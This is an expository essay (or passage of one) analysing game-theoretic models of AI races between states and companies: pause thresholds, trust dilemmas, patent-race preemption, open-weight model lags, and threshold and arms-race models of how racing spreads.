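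When capabilities are public, the follower stops competing at a certain point. If enmity is 0.5, the capability gap is 0.3 and the leader's safety level is 0.6, the follower would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.3 to overtake. That would give it about a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 60% chance of benefiting from the leader's success, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options are worth about 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further. The follower declines because overtaking would replace the leader's risk with a larger one. However, the leader has already lowered its safety to the level that deters the follower, and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

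In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to maximize safety. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1. When the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0, and in a disaster both states lose an amount C, which can be much larger than 1.

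When one of two equally capable states is racing, the other has a 50% chance of winning if it races too and an 18% chance if it pauses, according to the paper's formulas with the lower setting for technological uncertainty. If it races, 15% of its victories end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win is 42.5%. Pausing lowers that chance by about 24 percentage points, but it also lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15% to 12.3%, because the safer state sometimes wins. Racing is therefore the best reply unless a disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

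The threshold is much lower if the rival is pausing. Racing alone would raise a state's chance of a safe win by about 19.5 percentage points, but it would also raise the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%, so the state does better to pause once a disaster is about 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues name the four situations that these thresholds create. In the table, the second column of costs is for a leader that would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

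| Situation | What is stable | Cost of disaster, equal states | Cost of disaster, 90% leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 0.97 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not arise | 0.97 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

In Subversion, a leader that pauses still has a 67% chance of winning against a racing follower, and pausing cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to 5%. The follower's chance of winning is 33% if it races but only 10% if it pauses too, so it races as long as the cost of a disaster is below 3.7. Above that, the follower also pauses. It would still race if the leader did, but the leader no longer has any reason to race.

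Most of these numbers could easily be different. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of technological uncertainty, speed has less effect on who wins, and a state that pauses against an equal has a 32% chance of winning instead of 18%. The cost at which it should pause against a racer falls from 8.9 to 2.2. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, that cost falls from 8.9 to 5.9. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They weren't estimating how much danger one state adds by racing.

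The result also depends on what pausing means. A state that pauses in this model can still reach superintelligence first, so pausing is more like slow, careful development than a moratorium. If the state stopped altogether, its racing rival would certainly win and the chance of disaster would be 15%, the same as if both had raced. Stopping would give up any chance of victory without reducing the danger, so no value of C could make it the best reply. To lower the shared risk while its rival races, a state therefore needs some chance of winning safely or some other way to make the rival more careful.

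Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite public letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and Biden's order on AI safety. Some of this evidence is now weaker because Trump rescinded the order, and worry about AI doesn't show that a government values avoiding disaster at nearly nine times the benefit of winning. *The Selfish Moratorium*, in which the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven explains the paper in plain language, claims more modestly that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and leaves open whether the conditions for it exist today.

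### Trust and the Trojan horse

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. On those assumptions, a rival might attack an American project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

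The race is a stag hunt only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates when this holds by comparing how bad a catastrophe would be with how good winning would be. If the two are equal, racing alone stops being attractive once the winner has more than a 50% chance of losing control. That threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to Ash, who had said that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" for restraint to make sense. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

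The fear of coming second doesn't affect this threshold, because under mutual restraint in the post's model nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody comes second. In the RAND model, two countries that hold back are still competing for AGI, but more slowly, and a larger first-mover advantage makes each more tempted to speed up. A complete halt may therefore be easier to sustain than an agreed slowdown, if each side can be sure that the other has stopped.

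A country can hold back without being sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman point out that the better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, the less confident a state needs to be in its rival. In the RAND example with c = 3, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same. The threshold is the gain from speed divided by c, so for a country that feared disaster enough to put c at 16, a 10% chance of restraint would be enough to justify the risk of being cheated.

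Even so, a state that takes the danger seriously may still race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If the United States thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, it will build, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. If China were equally likely to lose control, the United States would also hold back without an agreement, provided it considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

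This argument is of little use to a state whose rival has already committed to racing, since matching a racer is still the best reply in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's case mainly weakens premise 1, because a state that prefers mutual restraint has no reason to race if the others hold back. The possibility of war also makes the added risk harder to judge. They note that a state is less likely to attack a rival's project if it thinks it can win the race itself. By staying in the race, a follower might therefore reduce the danger of war while increasing the danger of losing control.

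In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether racing is a good reply at all. Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing chess with great determination, but if all the prizes are for checkers, the event isn't really a chess tournament. Developers can likewise race in a situation that doesn't reward racing. Grace pictures several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Because nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, seeing another city pull one in is not by itself a reason to do the same.

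The comparison works best for dangers that fall mainly on whoever takes the risk. Soldiers inside a horse attack the city that let it in, so a second city that copies the first exposes itself to a danger it could have avoided. In the RAND model, by contrast, the first city's soldiers destroy both cities, and a second horse makes no difference. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace had already listed several factors that could change the game, including how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. She compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person thinks of sprinting because somebody else might sprint less carefully. Every extra runner adds weight to the ice, so the added risk could be large even though everyone shares the danger.

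### How people race in an experiment

These models describe what an actor should do given its aims. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They paired online participants as rival companies and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, far more than it could expect to earn from the rounds.

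Only a company that won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, and both failed. They expected people facing a 90% maximum risk to play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not.

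They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, covering every round after the first. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits the idea that people match a rival's acceleration.

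The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among participants who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe, so those who were behind took more risks. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first moves (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

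Because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The two also warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since each move depends on everything both players have done before. A participant may play Unsafe after a rival does because earlier rounds pushed both of them toward it. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up study, frontier language models played the same game and adopted more extreme policies than people did.

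For premise 4, the experiment's main limitation is that the risk was private. A participant who played Unsafe endangered only their own earnings, and one who stayed Safe faced no setback, whatever the rival did. The experiment grew out of work such as *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of AI races in which the danger also falls only on developers who ignore safety. In the race that premise 4 describes, staying safe does not remove the danger. Participants who matched an unsafe rival took on a risk they could have avoided completely, so people might be even more willing to match one when they face the danger either way.

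## What a trailing actor can do besides match

Matching a faster rival makes sense only for an actor that might catch up and would lose a lot by coming second. Premises 2 and 3 assume both conditions. Economists studying patent races in the 1980s found that a firm visibly behind its rival often quits. People who agree that advanced AI will matter enormously still disagree about how much a country or company would lose by getting it a few months after a rival.

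### Why a visible lead can end a race

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, starts with a running race in which running is painful, and more so at higher speeds. A runner who begins some distance behind may give up, expecting the leader to outdo any effort the follower could reasonably make. The leader can then win without running particularly fast.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed how far this reasoning can go. In their simplest model, two firms want the same patent. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its chance of making the discovery in a given month grows with the number of months it has already worked. Neither can work faster than the other, and a firm that stops can't come back. A firm researching alone would expect to profit, but if both kept going until one succeeded,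 each would expect to lose money. One firm, the leader, started slightly earlier.

A firm's research becomes more promising with experience, so each firm would eventually expect a profit from carrying on, even against a rival that never quit. The leader reaches that point first and will then certainly stay. The follower can still expect only losses, so it has to leave.

The follower can work this out at the start. In the early months, the chance of an immediate discovery is worth less than the research costs, so the only reason to fund those months is to build experience for later. A follower that knows it will leave before that experience pays off has no reason to begin.

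A head start of a single day would be enough to make the follower drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It happens even though discovery is partly luck, and even if a follower that stayed in the race would have almost as good a chance of winning as the leader.

The result assumes that neither firm can bind itself in advance. If the follower could commit to doing research no matter what, the leader might be the one to quit, since staying would lose it money. Likewise, the one of Schelling's two drivers who couldn't stop made the other yield. When the prize is too small for two racers to profit, a commitment to accelerate can make rivals quit rather than follow.

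### What keeps a follower in the race

In these models, a follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. It can have that chance when research moves in jumps. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a race in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design. A follower may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which puts it ahead and may lead the former leader to quit. Both firms can therefore compete for a while even though the market won't support two of them to the end. A new training method could have the same effect in AI if it made a lead in the old method less useful.

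Hidden progress also gives a follower hope. The detection lag is the time between a change in an actor's pace and when its rivals learn of it. In another of the 1983 models, this lag is one period. Each firm chooses in every period whether to take no steps, one step or two steps toward the invention, and learns its rival's choice only when the period ends. Hurrying is wasteful because taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

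Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. The model then gives these results.

| Position | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| Level, with up to four steps to go | Both firms take two steps | Both firms take two steps |
| Follower one step behind, leader one step from the end | Takes one step 40% of the time, two steps 60% | Quits 70% of the time, takes two steps 30% |
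| Follower two or more steps behind | Takes one step at a time | Quits |

Two firms that are level with four steps to go each spend 8 on hurrying for an even chance of winning 20, so each expects a net gain of 2. A firm with no rival would spend 4 and gain 16.

When the follower is one step behind, both firms choose their moves at random because neither can safely be predictable. If the follower knew the leader would take one step, it would take two and draw level. If it knew the leader would take two, it would quit, and the leader would then prefer the cheaper single step. On average, the follower gains nothing by staying in the race. A follower two steps behind quits at once, because it could at best close the gap to one step, and that position is worth nothing to it.

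A shorter detection lag makes the follower give up sooner. Halving the lag halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes, and as the lag approaches zero, any lead ends the race. This complicates premise 2, in which rivals respond to acceleration because they can see it, since a follower that sees exactly how far behind it is may respond by dropping out.

In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, two players take turns to move. Which one wins depends on how far each is from the finish, how efficiently it makes progress, how much it values the prize and how patient it is. Once one player is far enough ahead on these measures combined, the other gives up, and the winner carries on exactly as if it had no rival. A player with further to go can therefore still drive out one that values the prize less.

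Vickers's thesis also covers races in which one player's only aim is to stop the other from winning, as a monopolist might want to keep a new firm out of its market. That aim gives the player a strategic advantage. A government that wants AGI mainly to keep a rival from getting it first is in a similar position and may be harder to discourage than a company seeking profit.

Followers don't usually quit outright when progress is more uncertain. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, provide some experimental support. They paired people at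 random in laboratory patent races and found that average effort was highest among players who were tied.

An actor that accelerates early can push close rivals to work harder and lead distant ones to slow down or leave the race. A leader with no close rivals has less reason to hurry. A discouraged follower may still be unsafe, since it may neglect safety to catch up on a smaller budget.

These models fit companies better than states. A firm that drops out of a patent race loses nothing further and can return to its other business, but a state that drops out of a race to AGI may have to live under whoever wins. If coming second is terrible, there is more to gain by coming first, so two governments that fear losing may have good reason to enter a contest that would be unprofitable for two firms. Still, higher stakes don't give a follower a reason to continue if it can't change the result.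 In the 1983 model with hidden progress, a bigger prize makes closely matched firms compete over a longer distance, but a firm two steps behind quits however big the prize is.

Many AI developers have stayed in the market despite trailing the leaders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. So many have probably stayed because a developer with the tenth-best model can still find customers, whereas a patent race rewards only the winner.

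### The case that second place is ruinous

People who fear second place usually fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which reserves the term for a lead big enough to bring "complete world domination". The holder would have to be able to overcome all its opponents, including those with nuclear weapons, so having better weapons than everyone else would not be enough.

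The usual route to such an advantage is AI that does AI research. Each generation of systems helps build the next, so progress compounds, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The first developer to build such AI speeds up while its rivals continue at the old pace.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and that automating its research makes the research ten times as fast. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old speed. The follower is still four months behind by the calendar, but the difference between their systems is ten times what it was. If the leader's speed keeps rising, the difference grows further.

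The leader then has to turn better AI into power. On this view, many AGI systems could do most or all of an economy's work and speed up science and engineering. The resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority, perhaps including a way to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner, whose forecast is the best-known statement of the case, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake.

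Each step could fail separately. AI might automate research without causing an intelligence explosion, or an explosion might produce brilliant systems that still need years to build enough weapons. But the argument can hold even if some steps are unlikely. A government may consider a 10% chance of permanent domination enough reason to race, just as a small chance of extinction could be enough to make it stop.

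### The case that a follower can live with it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose systems are only slightly worse. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would depend on the size of the gap, so a country could reach AGI first without ever getting far enough ahead to dominate the others.

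Several things could keep the gap small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up with it. A follower can also use distillation or steal the leader's technology. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on an influential five-level security scale, and only the top level would protect them against a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

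Imitation would be less useful during an intelligence explosion. A stolen model would put the thief level with the leader at first, but if progress were ten times faster than before, the copy would be out of date within weeks. The thief would also need enough chips to run its own automated research. Theft therefore protects a follower best if the follower can steal repeatedly and already has a lot of computing power, which China might have but most countries don't.

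A follower that can't catch up can still try to hold the leader back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state about to be subjugated would consider sabotage or even missile strikes, and they doubt that developers could currently stop a strong adversary from halting work at a data centre. This makes domination by the leader less likely, but the follower would still have to choose between submission and a possible war.

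They also argue that an intelligence explosion might leave no human in charge of the resulting systems, in which case nobody would hold a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to value winning less, but it shouldn't reassure the follower, because AI that has escaped its makers' control threatens other countries too.

In a 2024 book on technology and the rise of great powers, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy than from inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this largely to America's broad base of mechanical engineers, who put machine tools to use in one industry after another.

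Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to war in 2023 and, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Much of a country's military strength depends on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly even a very clever AI could produce them.

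How far this history applies depends on whether AI can do the work of adoption itself. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and train engineers. AGI, by definition, could do the engineers' mental work, and it would arrive over networks that already exist. But it would still need factories, mines and power stations, which take time to build. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for AI that resembles today's and for advantages that depend on physical production. It is weaker for a sudden advantage in something like cyberattack, which depends mostly on software.

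Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their initial prisoner's dilemma table. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because domination is less certain, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger. Holding back is now as good as racing if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, an actor still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They decline to say whether an actor should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, partly because extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination.

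They leave the payoff for holding back against a racer at 0. But if a lead is less likely to end in domination, coming second should also be less bad. Only the order of the payoffs matters in this table, so if this payoff rose above 1, holding back would become the best reply even to a committed racer.

In the RAND model described earlier, coming first was worth 10, coming second was worth 2, and matching an accelerating rival brought an expected gain of 1.6. If coming second is worth 6 instead, the gain falls to 0.8, and half as much added risk would make declining the better choice. Followers who can copy the leader cheaply have less to gain by racing, so less fear of disaster is enough to keep them out.

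### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer, as a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. The two gaps aren't identical, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

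*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured, on 3 December 2026, how long open-weight models had taken to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three.

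How far behind followers appear to be depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private tests or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions, which would make followers look closer than they are. The new index also contains different kinds of task, which may explain part of the change.

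Estimates of the gap in cyberattack ability, where a short lead could matter militarily, are in the same range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a model Anthropic had released in June.

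In a fast-moving field, a follower can be only months behind and still be less than half as good at something important. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

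Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows how to convert a lag in time into a gap in ability. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, closed models with the same lead could do tasks more than 20 times as long, so a lag that looks harmless now could matter a great deal.

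The lag also doesn't show whether a follower could lead. Part of a follower's speed comes from knowing what works and from training on the leader's outputs. A follower that stays four months behind for years may be able to overtake at any time, or may keep up only because it has a leader to follow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, a still-maturing domestic chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. That would suggest that Chinese developers had depended heavily on American chips and models.

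Finally, these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A leader that keeps its strongest model for its own research may be further ahead than published scores indicate. This matters most to people worried about automated research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

There is still some evidence on the commercial form of premise 3. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026. Through the end of 2026, followers kept matching the leaders' earlier results within months. SemiAnalysis describes an earlier case, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests of the time in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Nobody has been left behind in the way Anthropic predicted, though the leaders have kept advancing too.

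Following can also be a good business. Mozilla's September edition found an open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the older Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. The newsletter Interconnects describes a divided market in which followers get the familiar work, which becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it, and leaders get the new, more valuable work that the best closed models keep making possible.

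Whether followers can keep this up may depend more on money than on talent. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap depends on economics, since revenue from AI pays for further investment. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A follower with few paying customers would lack both the revenue and the feedback. On the evidence so far, a company in second place can do reasonably well for a few years, but a government can infer little from that about what second place would mean once AI can automate its own development.

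### States with no frontier developer

Most states can't match the leaders. A country with no frontier developer has almost no chance of coming first whether it races or not, so even a strong fear of coming second gives it little reason to try. It still has to decide whose AI to use and how much to depend on the supplier.

The simplest option is to buy access to the best closed models. This gives a country the leaders' abilities without the cost of developing them, but the supplier can raise the price or end the service, possibly on its government's orders. Chips create a similar dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, exempting a few close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. Countries that had planned data centres around American chips saw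 that another government could quickly change their access.

Open-weight models reduce the risk of being cut off. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so a government can keep running it on its own machines whatever the developer later decides. AISI warns about this, and also warns that users can strip out the model's safeguards. The government will still need chips, and its model will be several months behind the frontier. It also relies on foreign companies to keep publishing new versions, and on foreign governments to let them. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban and then declined to impose one.

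Some countries build their own models without trying to reach the frontier. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Mozilla also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. None of these projects makes a country a contender for AGI, but they meet needs that the leading companies have little commercial reason to serve. If Ding is right about adoption, a country that uses ordinary AI widely could gain more than one that spends the same money trying and failing to lead.

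A few of these states have considerable bargaining power because the leaders depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory that AI systems need. The European Union has a large market, and its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there.

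Using this power can invite retaliation, and a country that stopped exporting chips or machines would damage one of its own most valuable industries. A stronger ally may also decide how the country uses its leverage. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after pressure from the United States, so Dutch control over the machines has mostly slowed one side of the race. To slow both sides, the Netherlands would have to be willing to withhold the machines from chipmakers that supply American companies as well.

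Countries without such an industry have much less to bargain with individually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up in time. Countries would then depend on foreign AI much as they now depend on foreign aircraft or medicines, which they manage by keeping several suppliers. If AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a contract with the winner will offer little protection, because the winner could break it without consequences. A country in that position would do better to use whatever influence it has before anyone wins.

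## How one rival that will not stop affects everyone else

One actor that will race no matter what can draw in all the others. Whether it does depends on how willingness to race varies among them. Fear of such an actor can also start a race among rivals who would rather hold back. A small suspicion may be enough if racing would protect an actor from a determined rival. But if the race is heading for a disaster that would ruin everyone, an actor may do better to stop even when it thinks its rival probably won't.

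### How a race spreads among many actors

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose ten actors are deciding whether to race. The first has a threshold of 0, so it races even if nobody else does. The second has a threshold of 1, the third a threshold of 2, and so on up to 9. The first actor starts, so the second joins. With two racing, the third joins, and this continues until all ten are racing, although nine of them would have stayed out if the first had.

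If the second actor's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first actor still races, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the race stops there. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. In Granovetter's example, one such change determines whether a crowd of 100 people riots. A newspaper would describe the crowd that riots as a mob of radicals and the other as one troublemaker among solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed.

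How many actors race depends on where in the chain the change comes. If the actor with a threshold of 5 raises it to 6, five actors race and five don't. If the last actor raises its threshold from 9 to 10, the other nine race anyway. A gap near the start keeps the most actors out of the race, but a second unconditional racer can close it. Two actors are then already racing, so one with a threshold of 2 will join, and the chain continues.

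A single committed actor is therefore not always enough to lock in the rest. A second actor must be willing to follow the first, a third to follow those two, and so on. Anyone who wants to stop the spread needs to persuade only the actor whose decision would bring in the next.

The model leaves out much of what drives a technology race. It counts every racer equally, but the United States may care more about China's decision than about the decisions of five smaller countries. Nobody in the model drops out, whereas followers in patent races often quit when they fall too far behind. If each new racer adds to the danger, some actors may also become less willing to join as more join. Granovetter also doesn't try to explain why actors have the thresholds they do.

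### How fear alone can start a race

Granovetter's actors wait to see what others do, but governments often have to start a weapons programme before they know whether a rival has started one, so they act on what they expect. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a very small chance that the other side is determined to arm can then make an arms race certain.

In the model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons, without seeing the other's decision. Arming lowers a government's payoff, for reasons that may include money, politics and conscience, and each government knows only its own reduction. Suppose that these reductions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that being unarmed against an armed rival lowers the payoff by 12, and that being the only one armed raises it by 0.1. A government's payoffs are then as follows.

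| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −12 |
| It arms | 0.1 minus its cost | minus its cost |

A government with a cost below 0.1 gains by arming even if its rival holds back. The chance that a government is like this is only 1%. Any other government would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if it were sure its rival would.

A government with a cost just above 0.1 loses almost nothing by arming, so a 1% chance of facing an armed rival is enough to make it arm. In this example, that 1% chance leads every government with a cost below about 0.22 to arm. The chance of facing an armed rival is then 2.2%, which leads governments with costs up to 0.36 to arm. By the eighteenth round of this reasoning, even a government with a cost of 10 arms.

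Both governments reason through all these rounds before either has built anything. Both are then certain to arm, although there is a 98% chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström trace the idea to Schelling, who imagined a homeowner with a gun meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid.

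The fear spreads to everyone if the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every cost, the chance that a rival's cost is lower, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least as large as the cost itself. In the example, half of all possible rivals have a cost below 5 and the loss is 12, so the product is 6 and the condition holds at 5. It also holds at every other cost.

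A gap in the range of costs can stop the spread, as a gap in thresholds does in Granovetter's crowd. Suppose the same 1% are determined to arm, but everyone else has a cost above 5. A 1% chance of facing an armed rival leads only governments with costs below 0.22 to arm, and there are none apart from the original 1%. Restraint can then survive, but it isn't guaranteed, because arming is still the best reply to a rival that arms.

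The chain also needs uncertainty on both sides. If both governments knew that one of them had a high cost of arming, that government could hold back and its rival would have little reason to fear it. In this model, each government is afraid largely because the other may arm out of fear, so making one side's motives plain can calm both.

### How talk can restore restraint

Talk seems unlikely to help here. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so they all have a reason to sound peaceful. If they all send the same message, nobody learns anything. Asking aggressive governments to identify themselves doesn't work either. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if every government with a cost below some level called itself a hawk, and every other government called itself a dove, both would arm with certainty.

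They find an arrangement that does work, in which the most and least aggressive governments both call themselves doves and only those in between call themselves hawks. For the example above, their equations give these groups.

| Type | Cost of arming | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.53 | 15.3% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 1.53 to 2.05 | 5.2% | Hawk |
| Normal | Above 2.05 | 79.5% | Dove |

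If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't very tough. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm.

Each group prefers the message it sends. Normal governments say "dove" because saying "hawk" would draw them into more arms races. Very tough governments also say "dove", but they do so to keep their rivals unarmed while they arm. Fairly tough governments care most about doing the same as their rival. They say "hawk" because this ensures a match: if both governments say "hawk", neither arms, and if only one does, both arm.

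Both governments in the example were certain to arm without talking, but if they talk, there is a 63% chance that neither does. That chance rises to 95% if the gain from arming alone is 0.001 instead of 0.1, so that only one government in 10,000 is determined to arm.

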